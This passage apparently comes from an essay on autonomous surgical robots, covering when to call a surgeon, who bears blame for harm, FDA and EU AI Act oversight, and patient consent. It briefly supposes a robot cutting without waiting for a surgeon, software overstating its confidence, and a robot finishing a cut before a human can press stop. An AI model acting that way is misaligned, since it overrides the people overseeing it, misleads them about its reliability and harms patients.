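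Bendel asks whether an autonomous robot needs a surgeon to assist in certain situations. The gallbladder case suggests that the robot should call a surgeon before it needs one. Suppose it sees the inflammation soon after the first incision and calls then. If it can fill 80% of the waiting time with safe and useful work, the delay causes 1 unit of harm instead of 5. The expected harm of calling is then 1.6, the same as when the surgeon was next door, and the robot no longer has a reason to cut. A duty to call for help should therefore apply when the robot predicts a difficult decision, not only when it faces one. Some of these calls will be unnecessary, which will burden the surgeon and perhaps other patients.

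### Responsibility for harm

O'Sullivan and colleagues (2019) divide responsibility for autonomous surgical robots into accountability, liability and culpability. Roughly, accountability means having to explain what happened, liability means having to pay for the harm, and culpability means deserving punishment. A robot can help with accountability by keeping a good record, but it has no money to pay for harm. Culpability makes the least sense for a machine.

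Jones and Bramstedt leave ultimate accountability with the surgeon. Nagy and Haidegger expect liability to shift gradually from the surgeon to the manufacturer as robots become more autonomous. The two views are compatible, because the surgeon can be the one who has to explain an injury while the manufacturer pays for it. But blaming a surgeon for a cut she had no time to stop would be unfair and would not improve the robot.

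It would be fairer to assign blame according to who made each decision. A surgeon who approved a cut after seeing a clear image of the wrong duct should answer for approving it. If the software reported 95% confidence but was right only 85% of the time, the manufacturer should answer for the false figure. The hospital should answer for starting an operation with no surgeon within reach. Rob van den Hoven van Genderen, a contributor to van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, argues that the law should treat machines as acting only on behalf of a human being, which would prevent all three from shifting the blame to the robot.

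### Regulation and patients' consent

American regulators still assume that the surgeon is in control. Lee and colleagues report that since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that these machines need a surgeon's direct and continuous control. The agency treats them all as moderate-risk devices. For those at Levels 2 and 3, the safeguard is that the surgeon must review what the robot proposes to do.

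Of the 49 robots, 44 reached the market by a route that requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Each new model may differ only slightly from the last, but the changes can add up to a much more complex machine, a problem known as predicate creep. Only 19 of the 49 had data from clinical testing, although all three Level 3 robots did. This level of evidence would be too low for a robot that made medical decisions.

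Level 4 and 5 robots might instead need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest procedure. Yang and colleagues cite a survey in which bringing a device to market this way cost $94 million on average, compared with $31 million by the usual route. They also see a gap in the law, because the FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, and a Level 5 robot would be a device that practices medicine. They suggest the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot as it licenses surgeons. A licensing examination could include cases such as the refused open operation, which a hardware test would leave out.

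In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation covers surgical robots. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and they should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements had not begun to apply to medical devices by December 2026. A stop button on a surgical robot might satisfy the wording, but it would be of little use if the robot finished the cut before anyone could press it.

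Patients may not want surgical robots to have as much autonomy as regulators allow, since Bigman and Gray found that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Yang and colleagues expect people to accept more risk from medical robots as self-driving cars become common. That may well happen, but the safety record of self-driving cars is not evidence that robots can perform surgical tasks such as recognising a bile duct.

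Sullins expects the imbalance of trust between surgeon and patient to grow as robots suggest or choose surgical strategies. He also warns of "reverse adaptation", in which people change their social norms to suit a technology's limitations. A hospital would do this if it reduced the consent conversation to a few boxes its robot could read.

It would be better to ask patients about particular decisions. A patient might let a robot sew up her bowel but want a surgeon to decide whether to cut now or remove part of her gallbladder. A consent form that mentions only "robotic surgery" cannot record that preference, because the phrase covers both a da Vinci, which makes no decisions, and a Level 4 robot, which would make this one for her.
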